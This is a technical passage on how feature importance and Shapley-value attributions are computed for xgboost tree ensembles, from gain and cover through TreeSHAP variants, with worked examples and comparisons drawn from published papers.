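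Average monthly hours ranks fifth by gain, third by cover and second by frequency. The model splits on it 23 times, but on average each split reduces the loss only about a quarter as much as a split on satisfaction level. Frequency gives a split in the fiftieth tree the same weight as the first split of the first tree, although the early trees usually account for most of the reduction in loss, which is why Karbowiak plots gain on a logarithmic scale. Cover gives more weight to splits near the root, where more rows pass, and in a classifier also to splits in early trees, where each row has more cover.

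Other software uses the same names for different quantities. In ELI5, a Python library for explaining models, gain and cover are averages per split. Averaging gain leaves the order of the six features unchanged here. But work accident, which has the lowest total cover of the six, has the highest average cover, because it has only three splits and many rows pass through them. The label "importance by cover" is therefore ambiguous unless a report specifies total or average.

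### One function, opposite rankings

The running example uses squared error with both penalties set to zero, so every $h$ is 1. Dividing a split's stored gain by the number of rows then gives the reduction in variance from that split. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (Zhou and Hooker, 2019) defines the score in this form for regression trees.

The function's variance over the data is 0.203. Tree A splits on X2 first, which reduces the variance by 0.043, and its split on X1 removes the remaining 0.160. Tree B splits on X1 first, for a gain of 0.045, and its two splits on X2 remove the remaining 0.158.

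| | Tree A, X1 | Tree A, X2 | Tree B, X1 | Tree B, X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.160 | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Cover | 66 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Number of splits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

By gain, X1 is nearly four times as important as X2 in tree A, and X2 is more than three times as important as X1 in tree B. Most of the variance comes from the corner where the output is 1, and isolating that corner takes both tests, so the feature tested second gets the credit for what the two achieve together. Averaging over the two orders would give 0.102 for X1 and 0.100 for X2, a near-tie that agrees with permutation importance.

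In this example, adding more trees does not average out the effect of split order. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first tree removes 30% of every row's distance from the mean. The residuals keep the same pattern at 70% of the size, so boosting chooses the same split in every later round. Testing X1 first has an advantage of only 0.002, yet X2 ends up with 78% of the total gain regardless of the number of trees. A random forest would do better here, because the advantage is so small that resampling the rows would change which feature is tested first from tree to tree.

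Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that a feature's gain can fall when the model comes to depend on it more. Their training data has equal numbers of rows for the four combinations of fever and cough. The first model returns 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 otherwise, and its tree tests fever first. The second model adds 10 to the output whenever the patient has a cough, and its tree tests cough first. The gain for cough falls from 800 to 625, while the gain for fever rises from 400 to 800. The number of splits on cough also falls from two to one.

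The gain for cough falls only because the order of the splits changes. If the second tree had still tested fever first, the gain for cough would have risen to 1,025. The reordering follows from how training works, since it splits first on the feature that is most useful on its own. When features work together, the first split receives less gain. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that gain and split counts are not reliable measures of global importance. That is right for comparisons between features that interact. If the effects of independent features simply add up, each feature has the same gain in every order, and this objection does not apply.

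### Features with many possible splits

Gain can also be biased by the number of values a feature can take, even without interactions. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated 120 rows with five features unrelated to the outcome, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 simulations, the random forests' version of gain strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. When the two-category feature was changed to shift the probability of the outcome from 0.3 to 0.7, gain still failed to pick it out.

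The cause resembles multiple testing. A feature with two categories offers one way to divide the rows, while one with four unordered categories offers seven. The algorithm keeps the best division it finds, so a feature with more candidates has more chances to look useful by luck. Strobl and colleagues also found that drawing rows with replacement, as random forests traditionally do, exaggerates chance associations. Xgboost by default uses every row for every tree, so only the bias toward features with more candidate divisions carries over. In the employee data, monthly hours can take a couple of hundred values and work accident only two, which may explain part of the high frequency of monthly hours.

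Gain also overstates a feature's usefulness because xgboost measures it on the same rows it used to choose the split. *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2023) proves that without penalties, the gain of a split on the training data is never negative, even for a random split on an irrelevant feature. This is because two fitted leaf values always match the training rows at least as well as one. In the paper's simulation, the outcome was 0.1 times a binary feature plus noise, but an irrelevant six-category feature and an irrelevant continuous feature both received more gain than the binary one.

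The software rescales the scores to add up to 1, so the table doesn't show when a model has learned nothing. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, trained small decision trees on two features after flipping half the labels at random, which makes the outcome unpredictable. One tree was 52% accurate and still had importances of 0.83 and 0.17.

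Gain is less reliable in deeper trees. Zhou and Hooker simulated ten features, of which only a binary feature had an effect, and a weak one. In regression forests of depth three, the binary feature's average rank by gain was 3.71. At depth ten it ranked last in all 100 repetitions, because splits deep in a tree are based on few rows and mostly fit noise. Zhou and Hooker also added a column of random numbers to census data about income, and it ranked third among 14 features by gain.

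### Corrections that use held-out data

Zhou and Hooker show that, in regression, keeping the trees and recalculating each split's gain on held-out rows overcorrects. The leaf values fit noise in the training data, so splits on irrelevant features make predictions on new rows worse and get negative scores. Zhou and Hooker instead combine the training and held-out calculations so that an irrelevant feature scores zero on average. With this correction, the random column's score in the census data fell to about zero, and the binary feature in the simulation had an average rank of about 1.5 at both depths.

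Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to boosted trees with any of the usual losses. The training gain contains $G^2/H$, which is $G$ times $G/H$, and $G/H$ is the leaf value with its sign reversed. They take the second factor from held-out rows, marked here with a prime:

$$\text{Gain}_{ub} = \frac{1}{2n}\left[G_L\frac{G'_L}{H'_L} + G_R\frac{G'_R}{H'_R} - G_I\frac{G'_I}{H'_I}\right]$$

Here $I$ is the node before the split and $n$ is the number of training rows. If the feature is irrelevant and the three held-out ratios each use the same number of rows, the ratios have the same expected value. Since $G_L + G_R = G_I$, the terms then cancel and the expected gain is zero. On 14 data sets with more than 30 features, retraining on the top 10%, 20% or 30% of features ranked by corrected gain gave better average predictions than using ordinary gain, permutation importance or SHAP to rank them.

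That result supports using the corrected score to choose features, but it is weaker evidence that the score is faithful to the model. If a model has split on a random column, that column does affect its predictions, so an importance score of zero is a better description of the data than of the model. A refused applicant whose own score fell because of such a split would want to know about it. Held-out data also doesn't fix the dependence on order. In the running example, held-out rows in the same proportions would give the same gains on average, so trees A and B would still give different importance scores.

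Other corrections are specific to forests, such as the one in *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018), which takes hardly longer to compute than the ordinary score. Some researchers change the training instead. Strobl and colleagues recommend forests that choose each split's feature by a significance test, which accounts for the number of categories, and that sample rows without replacement. *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* (2021) applies cross-validation to the choice of feature in boosting. Its extreme example is an ID column with a different value in every row, which would beat any real feature on the training data. Zhang and colleagues built a boosting algorithm that picks thresholds on one part of the data and features on another. Over 60 data sets, its average accuracy rank was 1.72, against 3.00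 for xgboost. These training methods may well produce better models, but they cannot explain an xgboost model that is already in use.

### Correlated features

When two features carry almost the same information, a model may split on either during training. Ayad and colleagues generated data in which the outcome depended only on X1, while X2 had a correlation of 0.9 with X1. A decision tree assigned all the importance to X1, whereas a random forest assigned 0.61 to X1 and 0.39 to X2, and both models were 100% accurate. Neither result is necessarily wrong, because the forest considers random subsets of features and some of its trees did split on X2.

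Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, report that boosting tends to concentrate importance on one member of a correlated group. They gave five correlated features equal effects and trained xgboost models with increasing numbers of trees. The leading feature's share of importance grew with the number of trees, but stayed flat when they averaged over independently trained models with the same total number of trees. They argue that the feature chosen first leaves residuals that favour choosing it again. The measurement is more convincing than this mechanism, because a partial fit on one feature removes more of that feature's signal than of its neighbour's, which should favour choosing the neighbour next.

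Because they measured importance with SHAP values, the concentration reflects the models' reliance on one feature and is not specific to gain. Averaging importance over models trained with different random seeds makes the ranking more repeatable and is a sensible way to learn which features matter in the data. Like refitting, though, it does not explain the one model a lender has deployed.

### Saabas attributions

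Gain produces one number per feature for the whole model. Ando Saabas proposed a similar calculation for a single prediction, which follows the row down each tree and credits every change in the average output to the feature tested at that node:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{\text{nodes on the path that test } i} \bigl(m_{\text{child}} - m_{\text{node}}\bigr)$$

Here $m$ is the average output of the training rows that reach a node, and the child is the node that the row enters next. ELI5 explains xgboost predictions this way. An explainer can recover the averages from a stored tree by averaging the leaf values below each node, weighted by cover. For the first employee in the HR data, the average in the first tree is about 0 at the root, 0.605 after the split on satisfaction level and 1.056 in the leaf. Satisfaction level therefore gets 0.605 and the number of projects gets 0.451.

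The attributions always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, but they depend on the order of the tests. In the running example, the prediction for the row with X1 below 0 and X2 above 0 is 0.740 below the average. In tree A, the average goes from 1.740 to 1.591 after the test of X2, then to 1 after the test of X1, so X2 gets −0.149 and X1 gets −0.591. In tree B, X1 gets −0.174 and X2 gets −0.566. KernelSHAP gave −0.395 to X1 and −0.345 to X2 for both trees.

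Lundberg and colleagues found the same fault in their fever and cough models. For a patient with both symptoms, the first model's Saabas attributions are 20 for fever and 40 for cough, although the two symptoms play identical roles in the function. The Shapley values are 30 each. When the researchers showed this tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points, most often people split them equally, and fewer chose the Saabas split than its reverse, 40 for fever and 20 for cough.

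Loecher and Qi (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, compared Saabas attributions with SHAP values on 164 classification data sets, for both random forests and xgboost. Within each data set, they correlated the two attributions for each feature across rows. The correlations were very strong for both kinds of model, including when they kept only the features that made up 80% of the total importance. They then retrained models on thousands of random subsets of features and checked how well the total importance of a subset predicted its loss. Global scores from the two methods predicted loss almost equally well, and the Saabas scores were orders of magnitude faster to compute.

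A likely reason for these results is that a feature appears at different depths in different trees. The results are reassuring for anyone who wants an overall picture, but less so for individual explanations. A correlation across rows stays at 1 even if one method doubles every attribution for a feature. A feature that usually sits low in the trees could be inflated in this way, and could then rank above another feature in the reasons given to one applicant. Loecher and Qi also point out that agreement with SHAP does not remove the bias from training data, because both methods inherit it.

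### Reading the record for what it is

The record of splits shows directly which columns the algorithm used in training. If a column that should be useless, such as a customer number, has a large share of the gain, the algorithm relied on it, and someone should find out why before the model goes into use. Gain is also good enough for rough comparisons between models. Caraker and colleagues use it to select models that rely on different features before spending time on SHAP values.

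A frequency of zero is stronger evidence than any positive score, because a feature that no tree tests cannot affect any prediction. In the employee model, the six features in the table account for 125 of the 130 splits. The other 13 columns share the remaining five, so at least eight of them have no effect. An explainer that uses only predictions would have to try every relevant combination of values to rule out an effect.

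An engineer can also use gain to find tests that a tree could do without. Where X1 is above 0, tree B tests X2 to separate an output of 2 from one of 2.03. That test has a gain of 0.000009, and removing it would change any prediction by at most 0.03.

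## TreeSHAP: exact Shapley values from the leaves of a tree

The Saabas method introduces features in a single order, the one in which the tree tests them, whereas a Shapley value averages over all orders. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) prove in *Explainable AI for Trees* that for binary features the two agree in the limit of infinitely many fully grown, completely random trees. Boosted trees are finite in number and not random, so exact Shapley values require the full average. For an arbitrary model with $M$ features, that takes $2^M$ average predictions, and KernelSHAP usually computes only a sample of them. TreeSHAP, a family of algorithms that use a tree's splits, leaf values and covers, computes the exact average with a tiny fraction of the computation.

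### One leaf at a time

The Shapley values for an ensemble are the sums of the Shapley values for its trees. In the same way, the Shapley values for a single tree are sums over its leaves, because a tree is a sum of terms, one for each leaf. Each term equals the leaf's value for rows that pass every test on the path to that leaf, and zero for all other rows. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) uses this argument to prove that one version of TreeSHAP is correct.

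A leaf term depends only on the features that its path tests. The trees in the employee model have depth two, so each path tests at most two features, and calculating each leaf term involves at most four subsets of known features instead of 524,288.

Even a short path through 16 different features has 65,536 subsets. An algorithm can add up all the subsets of a given size without listing them, because each leaf term is a product with one factor for each feature on the path.

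### Path-dependent values from cover

Suppose one knows only the features in the set $S$ for a given row. The path-dependent average prediction comes from a recursion that starts at the root:

$$g(j) = \begin{cases} \text{value of leaf } j & \text{if } j \text{ is a leaf} \\ g(\text{branch the row takes}) & \text{if } j \text{ tests a feature in } S \\ \dfrac{r_a\,g(a) + r_b\,g(b)}{r_j} & \text{if } j \text{ tests any other feature} \end{cases}$$

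Here $a$ and $b$ are the two branches below node $j$, and $r$ is cover. For tree A in the running example and the row with X1 below 0 and X2 above 0, knowing only X1 gives the cover-weighted average of both branches of the first test, 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.350. With only X2 known, the row goes to the second test, where the cover-weighted average is (27 × 1 + 39 × 2)/66 = 1.591.

The table splits these averages by leaf and applies the Shapley formula to each row.

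| Leaf of tree A | Neither known | X1 known | X2 known | Both known | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.03 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.690 |
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.660 | 0.409 | 1 | 0.490 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.780 | 0 | 1.182 | 0 | −0.981 | 0.201 |
| Sum | 1.740 | 1.350 | 1.591 | 1 | −0.490 | −0.250 |

The columns add up apart from rounding, and the two attributions sum to −0.740, as required. Tree B stores different covers and gives different attributions.

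The brute-force method runs the recursion for every subset of features and puts the results into the Shapley formula. In 2018 Lundberg and colleagues gave its running time as $O(TL2^M)$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each. For the employee model, that is 50 × 4 × 524,288, or about 105 million leaf visits to explain the prediction for one employee. The 2019 paper gives a bound $M$ times larger, which fits a version that repeats the recursion for each feature.

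### TreeSHAP

Lundberg and colleagues instead proposed an algorithm that walks through each tree once. On the way down, it keeps a list of the features tested so far, with two numbers for each. The first, used when the feature is unknown, is the share of cover that follows the branch. The second, used when the feature is known, is 1 if the row would follow the branch and 0 otherwise. The algorithm also keeps a separate weight for each possible number of known features, combining all subsets of that size, because the Shapley formula weights subsets by their size.

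A step called EXTEND updates these weights whenever the path reaches a new feature. At a leaf, UNWIND reverses this step for one feature at a time, which leaves the weights for subsets of the other features. If a path tests the same feature twice, UNWIND removes the earlier entry and EXTEND then adds a combined one.

For the leaf of tree A with a value of 1, the weights are 0.090, 0.178 and 0.333 for zero, one and two known features. Removing X1 leaves 0.330 and 0.500, which sum to 0.830. Knowing X1 raises its factor from 0.409 to 1, so X1 gets 0.830 × 0.591 × 1 = 0.490, which matches the table.

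In a tree of depth $D$, each EXTEND or UNWIND takes at most about $D$ operations. A leaf needs one UNWIND for each feature on its path, so it takes up to $D^2$ operations, and the whole ensemble takes $O(TLD^2)$. For the employee model this is 50 × 4 × 4 = 800, compared with 105 million. These counts leave out constant factors, but the algorithm was also fast in practice. In 2018 Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. They also checked the algorithm against brute force on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

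### GPUTreeShap

Explaining a large data set could still take longer than training the model. *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2022) sped up the calculation by running it on graphics processors (GPUs). Since each leaf's contribution depends only on its own path, a GPU can work on many paths at once. GPUTreeShap first lists every path and merges repeated tests of a feature into one range, so "age at least 30" and "age below 45" become a single condition. It then packs the paths into groups of 32 threads, the number the hardware runs in lockstep.

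On medium and large models, one GPU explained 10,000 rows 13 to 19 times as fast as 40 CPU cores. The slowest case fell from 930 seconds to 51. Small models gained little or nothing because starting the GPU took about as long as the work. For one medium model, the CPU was faster when there were fewer than about 200 rows. A GPU is therefore more useful to a lender for explaining a whole loan book than for writing a single refusal notice. The method also can't handle trees deeper than 32, since a path has to fit into one group of threads. Mitchell and colleagues note, however, that boosted models almost never go deeper than 16.

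### The polynomial form

GPUTreeShap spreads the same arithmetic over more processors. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Linear TreeShap*, reduced the arithmetic. For a given leaf, let $R$ be the leaf's term when no feature is known. Let $q_j$ be the number by which the term changes when feature $j$ becomes known. If the row passes all the tests of that feature on the path, $q_j$ is 1 divided by the feature's share of cover, and otherwise it is 0. Yu and colleagues put these numbers into a polynomial:

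$$G(y) = R\prod_{j}(q_j + y)$$

When one multiplies out the brackets, each coefficient collects all the subsets of one size. The Shapley value of feature $i$ at this leaf is then

$$\varphi_i = (q_i - 1)\,\psi\!\left(\frac{G(y)}{q_i + y}\right)$$

where $\psi$ adds up the coefficients with the Shapley weights. For the leaf with a value of 1, $R$ is 0.27, $q_1$ is 2.444 and $q_2$ is 1.515. Dividing out the factor for X1 leaves 0.409 + 0.270$y$. With two features, $\psi$ is the plain average of the two coefficients, 0.3395, and multiplying by 1.444 gives 0.490 again.

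This form is faster because the algorithm can add the polynomials of all the leaves below a branch and apply $\psi$ once for the branch, instead of once per feature at every leaf. This reduces the running time from $O(TLD^2)$ to $O(TLD)$ with no increase in memory.

The method is much less accurate in practice than in theory. It stores each polynomial as its values at fixed points, and converting those values to the weighted coefficients involves a matrix that magnifies rounding errors. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) found errors up to $10^{15}$ times as large as those of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap, which has a similar running time. "Exact" in this literature means that the formula contains no approximation, but computing it with finite precision can still give a wrong answer.

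### Eight fixed points

Quadrature-TreeSHAP, which Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, published in May 2026, replaces the coefficients with an integral. To see where the integral comes from, suppose that each feature becomes known at a random moment between 0 and 1. All orders are then equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If feature $i$ becomes known at time $p$, every other feature is already known with probability $p$, so its factor averages $(1-p) + p\,q_j$. Averaging over $p$ gives

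$$\varphi_i = R\,(q_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i}\bigl(1 + (q_j - 1)\,p\bigr)\,dp$$

For the same leaf, $R(q_1 - 1)$ is 0.39 and the integral of $1 + 0.515p$ is 1.258, so X1 once more gets 0.490.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature can evaluate such an integral by computing the product at a few fixed values of $p$ and taking a weighted sum. With $n$ points, the result is exact for any polynomial of degree up to $2n-1$. In the example, the single point $p = 0.5$ is enough. A path with $d$ different features produces a polynomial of degree $d-1$, so eight points give exact results for paths with up to 16 different features.

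For longer paths, eight points give an approximation with negligible error. Wettenstein and colleagues tested a model with up to 48 different features on a path and saw no practical improvement from using more points. In the same test, the original TreeSHAP became unstable once trees were deeper than 32, because it subtracts large, nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. The factors in the integral, by contrast, are all positive. Boosted trees rarely get that deep, so speed is the more useful gain for most people.

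The number of points no longer depends on the depth of the tree, so in practice the running time per row is proportional to the number of nodes, or $O(TL)$. Every path also requires the same eight evaluations, which suits processors that apply one instruction to several numbers at once. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that, for ordinary attributions, the method is algebraically equivalent to TreeGrad-Shap. They added the fixed number of points, an extension to interactions and fast code for XGBoost.

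They timed it on 12 XGBoost models, explaining 1,000 rows with each. On CPUs it was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. These are the four largest models, all with a depth of 16:

| Data set | Most different features on a path | TreeSHAP, seconds | Quadrature-TreeSHAP, seconds | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 8 | 29.0 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Forest cover | 14 | 0.178 | 0.031 | 5.7 |
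| Adult (census income) | 14 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images) | 16 | 51.8 | 5.6 | 9.2 |

The speedup grows with the number of different features on a path, as expected, since the amount of computation in the new method doesn't depend on that number. The formulas might suggest a larger speedup, since $D^2$ is 256 here and the new method uses eight points. On GPUs, the new method was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeShap. For interaction values, it was 3.80 to 58.11 times as fast as TreeSHAP on CPUs, but on GPUs GPUTreeShap was faster in three of 11 cases.

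Version 3.3.0 of xgboost uses the new algorithm for numerical stability and speed, according to XGBoost's release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*. Users do not have to change their code. Users of the Python package shap also benefit, because its tree explainer passes path-dependent calculations for xgboost models to xgboost.

### Comparing a row with background rows

All the algorithms described so far compute path-dependent values. The interventional version uses background data instead of cover. It compares the explained row with one background row at a time and averages the results.

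For each leaf, the algorithm looks at the features on which the two rows part ways. Let $a$ be the number of features for which only the explained row satisfies the path's tests, and $b$ the number for which only the background row does. If both rows fail the same test, no mixture of them can reach the leaf, so it contributes nothing. The same goes for a feature that would have to come from both rows at once. Otherwise exactly one mixture reaches the leaf, the one that takes the $a$ features from the explained row and the $b$ features from the background row. Laberge and Pequignot prove that a leaf with value $v$ then contributes

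$$+\,v\,\frac{(a-1)!\;b!}{(a+b)!} \quad\text{to each of the } a \text{ features,}\qquad -\,v\,\frac{a!\;(b-1)!}{(a+b)!} \quad\text{to each of the } b \text{ features}$$

We explain the usual row, with X1 below 0 and X2 above 0, against a background row with both signs reversed. In tree A, only the background row can reach the leaf of 2.03, so X2 gets −2.03. Only the explained row passes both tests for the leaf of 1, so each feature gets 0.5. Reaching the leaf of 2 takes X2 from the explained row and X1 from the background row, so this leaf adds 1 to X2 and subtracts 1 from X1. The totals are −0.50 for X1 and −0.53 for X2. The other three kinds of background row are simpler because at most one feature differs.

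| Background row | Share of rows | Its prediction | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 below 0, X2 above 0 | 0.27 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 above 0, X2 above 0 | 0.39 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| X1 below 0, X2 below 0 | 0.33 | 2.03 | 0 | −1.03 |
| X1 above 0, X2 below 0 | 0.01 | 2.03 | −0.50 | −0.53 |
| Weighted average | | 1.740 | −0.395 | −0.345 |

KernelSHAP produced the same two averages from predictions alone. Interventional TreeSHAP uses the tree structure only to compute them faster, and tree B would give the same result.

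With $R$ background rows, the running time is $O(TRL)$. Explaining one employee's prediction with 100 background rows takes 50 × 100 × 4 = 20,000 leaf visits, while exact calculation from predictions alone would take about 52 million of them. The 20,000 visits are still 25 times the 800 operations of the path-dependent version. SHAP's documentation warns that running time grows linearly with the background data and recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows.

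That recommendation brings back some sampling error. With 100 randomly drawn background rows in the running example, the attribution of X1 would have a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the gap between the two features. X2 would rank as more important than X1 more than a quarter of the time, compared with about 3% of the time with 1,000 rows. The algorithm is exact only for the background rows it receives, so a lender who draws new rows for each notice could give different reasons for identical applications. Fixing the rows in advance avoids this inconsistency, though the attributions still depend on which rows are chosen.

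Calculating Shapley values exactly also doesn't show that they rank features well. Li and colleagues prove that, with more than three features, there are always pairs of feature subsets for which no rule based on Shapley values can reliably determine which subset raises the prediction more. The $M$ attributions cannot preserve all the information in the $2^M$ averages used to calculate them. Li and colleagues propose ranking features by searching directly for those that raise the prediction most. This method did significantly better on two standard tests that reveal features in ranked order, but the result is less impressive than it sounds because the search optimises a quantity closely related to those tests.

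### How slow is sampling?

The most quoted argument for TreeSHAP over model-agnostic sampling is a 2019 estimate by Lundberg and colleagues of how long sampling would take to explain an xgboost model. The model had 2,300 trees, and the chronic kidney disease data had 333 features and 10,745 patient visits. They estimated that keeping the standard deviation below 1% of the tenth-largest feature impact would take almost 2 CPU days for attributions and over 3 CPU years for interaction values.

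The years of CPU time mentioned in the paper's introduction are for the interactions, which would take over two hours per visit if the estimate covered every visit. On the same assumption, 2 days works out to about 16 seconds per visit, which is tolerable for a single patient but slow for a whole data set. Lundberg and colleagues say the sampling methods are often practical for individual explanations. The test also favored sampling in one respect, because it replaced unknown features with the mean of the data instead of averaging over many background rows.

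These figures are for samplers from 2019. Covert and Lee's paired sampling, from 2020, needs fewer subsets for a given accuracy. Li and colleagues list several newer sampling schemes from 2023 and 2024, as well as methods that train a second model to predict the Shapley values. Training a predictor moves most of the computation to the start, which helps when there are many rows to explain, but the quality of the explanations depends on how well the predictor was trained. Better sampling has therefore probably narrowed the gap in attributions, although GPUs and quadrature have also made the tree-specific methods faster. Random sampling of subsets still leaves some error, which TreeSHAP avoids.

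### What fast, exact values make possible

When explanations are fast to compute, one can explain every row and look at the whole distribution of a feature's effects. Lundberg and colleagues did this for a model of mortality risk in 14,407 people. Some medical measurements had low average importance but a very large effect for a few people whose values were far out of range. A single importance score would hide such a feature, even though a doctor treating one of those people would want to know about it.

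#### Explaining the loss

An explainer can also divide a model's error, instead of its prediction, among the features to show which ones are making the model worse. Lundberg and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They trained it on one year of data, ran it on the next three, and deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The swap wasn't visible in the model's overall error, but the part of the error attributed to room 6 jumped at once. Plotting a feature's share of the error over time also revealed a real, unnoticed fault, a temporary configuration problem in the medical records that had corrupted the general anaesthesia feature.

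This application uses the interventional version because path-dependent values average raw scores tree by tree, and the loss of an average score is not the average loss. With one background row at a time, there are two actual scores to convert to losses. The result is still an approximation, though. Lundberg and colleagues say there is no simple way to carry Shapley values exactly through a nonlinear function. The software computes exact attributions for the raw score, then multiplies them all by the same factor so that they sum to the change in the loss.

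We can check the approximation on the background row with both signs reversed. If the true outcome is 1, the squared error is 1.061 for that row's prediction and 0 for the explained row's. Exact Shapley values divide this decrease into −0.500 for X1 and −0.561 for X2, while rescaling gives −0.515 and −0.546. The rescaled values are close enough for finding a broken data feed, but the two methods could differ more where the loss curves sharply.

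#### Dividing up R²

*Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees* (2024) introduced Q-SHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for squared error. It divides R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model accounts for, among the features. The squared error of a prediction $m$ for an outcome $y$ is $y^2 - 2ym + m^2$. The first term is fixed, and ordinary TreeSHAP handles the second. The third is the square of a sum of leaf terms, which expands into a sum over pairs of leaves. Each pair is again a product with one factor per feature, so the polynomial method works on pairs too.

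*qshap* (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes software for R and Python that does this for xgboost, lightgbm and catboost. The software treats each tree as a correction to the residuals left by the trees before it, so it needs to compare pairs of leaves only within each tree, not across trees. This takes $O(L^2D^2)$ operations per tree and row, which is practical for small trees but slow for large ones. Catboost's default trees apply the same test across each level, and a special version for these trees needs at most one calculation per leaf, however many rows there are.

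Jiang and colleagues use the example of an xgboost model of California house prices, with 50 trees of depth two. Its R² is 0.765, of which median income accounts for 0.466, ocean proximity for 0.115, longitude for 0.067 and latitude for 0.059. Unlike gain, these values have a clear unit, and the values for all features add up to R². But they were calculated on the training rows, so they include any improvement in fit that came from fitting noise. Q-SHAP also uses cover to fill in unknown features. In the running example, where R² is 1, X1 would get 0.44 and X2 0.56 in tree A, while X1 would get 0.56 and X2 0.44 in tree B.

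### The price of reading the trees

A tree-specific tool works only with models whose files it can read. SHAP's tree explainer supports xgboost, lightgbm, catboost, PySpark and most tree models in scikit-learn. Any other model needs a new parser or a model-agnostic explainer. Even a supported library can produce models that a tool can't read. Wettenstein and colleagues could not run an older interaction algorithm on their census models because its adapter did not accept xgboost's categorical splits. Exact attributions for xgboost trees that store several outputs in each leaf became available only in version 3.3.0.

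For an xgboost classifier, the tree explainer returns attributions on the log-odds scale by default. According to SHAP's documentation, attributions for probabilities and log loss are available only in interventional mode, for the same reason as above. One can convert the total to a probability afterwards, but there is no unique way to convert the individual attributions. A lender who wants to tell an applicant by how many percentage points a missed payment changed the predicted probability needs background data and has to accept the rescaling.

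Tree-specific tools also explain only the columns that the trees receive. If a pipeline replaces an applicant's missing income with the median, TreeSHAP reports the effect of the median, even though the applicant never stated that income.

One-hot encoding, which turns a category into several yes-or-no columns, causes a subtler problem. Suppose a model returns 1 for category A and 0 for B and C, and we compare a row in A with a background row in B. If the tree only tests for A, the A column gets the full credit of 1. Another tree might test for B first, return 0 if the row is in B, and otherwise test for A. It makes the same predictions for every real row. To explain this second tree, the interventional version mixes the two rows, which creates one row that belongs to both A and B and another that belongs to neither. The A and B columns then get 0.5 each, even though the original rows differ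 only in their category.

Here adding the two columns' Shapley values gives the right total, but in general the sum differs from the value the category would get as a single feature. Laberge and Pequignot derive a version of the algorithm that treats the columns as one, which the SHAP library did not support when they wrote. Training on the category directly avoids the problem, provided the explainer can read the resulting splits. Support for such training is on by default in xgboost 3.3.0.

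Finally, these tools depend on details that a library's developers can change. Jiang and colleagues need a separate parser for each of the three libraries, because each has its own conventions for missing values, starting scores and thresholds. A small mistake in a parser is enough to make the tool explain the wrong model. For example, Xgboost sends a row down the first branch if its value is strictly below the threshold, while scikit-learn also includes values equal to the threshold. In the first tree of the employee model, a parser with scikit-learn's rule would send dissatisfied employees with exactly three projects to the leaf with value 1.056 instead of the one with value 0.283.

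A format change that crashes the parser is obvious, but others can cause silent errors. To catch these, SHAP's tree explainer can check that the attributions and the average prediction add up to the model's output. The check is quick and would expose the misplaced employees, but it runs only for raw scores. Calling xgboost's built-in attributions avoids the separate parser, since the same library writes and reads the trees.

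## How two trees with identical predictions get different explanations

Even when a parser reads every tree correctly, path-dependent TreeSHAP can give different attributions for two models that always make the same predictions. In the running example, both trees predict 1 for the row with X1 below 0 and X2 above 0, and the mean prediction is 1.7402. The only other values in the two-feature Shapley formula are $v_1$, the average prediction with only X1 known, and $v_2$, the average with only X2 known.

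$$\varphi_1 = \tfrac12(v_1 - 1.7402) + \tfrac12(1 - v_2), \qquad \varphi_2 = \tfrac12(v_2 - 1.7402) + \tfrac12(1 - v_1)$$

| Method | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree A | 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.3502 | (27 × 1 + 39 × 2)/66 = 1.5909 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | (33 × 2.03 + 27 × 1)/60 = 1.5665 | 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.4000 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
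| Interventional, either tree | 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.3502 | 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.4000 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | (33 × 2.03 + 27 × 1)/60 = 1.5665 | (27 × 1 + 39 × 2)/66 = 1.5909 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

The last row assumes that the data are spread evenly over each quarter of the square, so a feature's exact value gives no more information than its sign. Each pair of attributions sums to −0.740, so every pair would pass a check on its sum.

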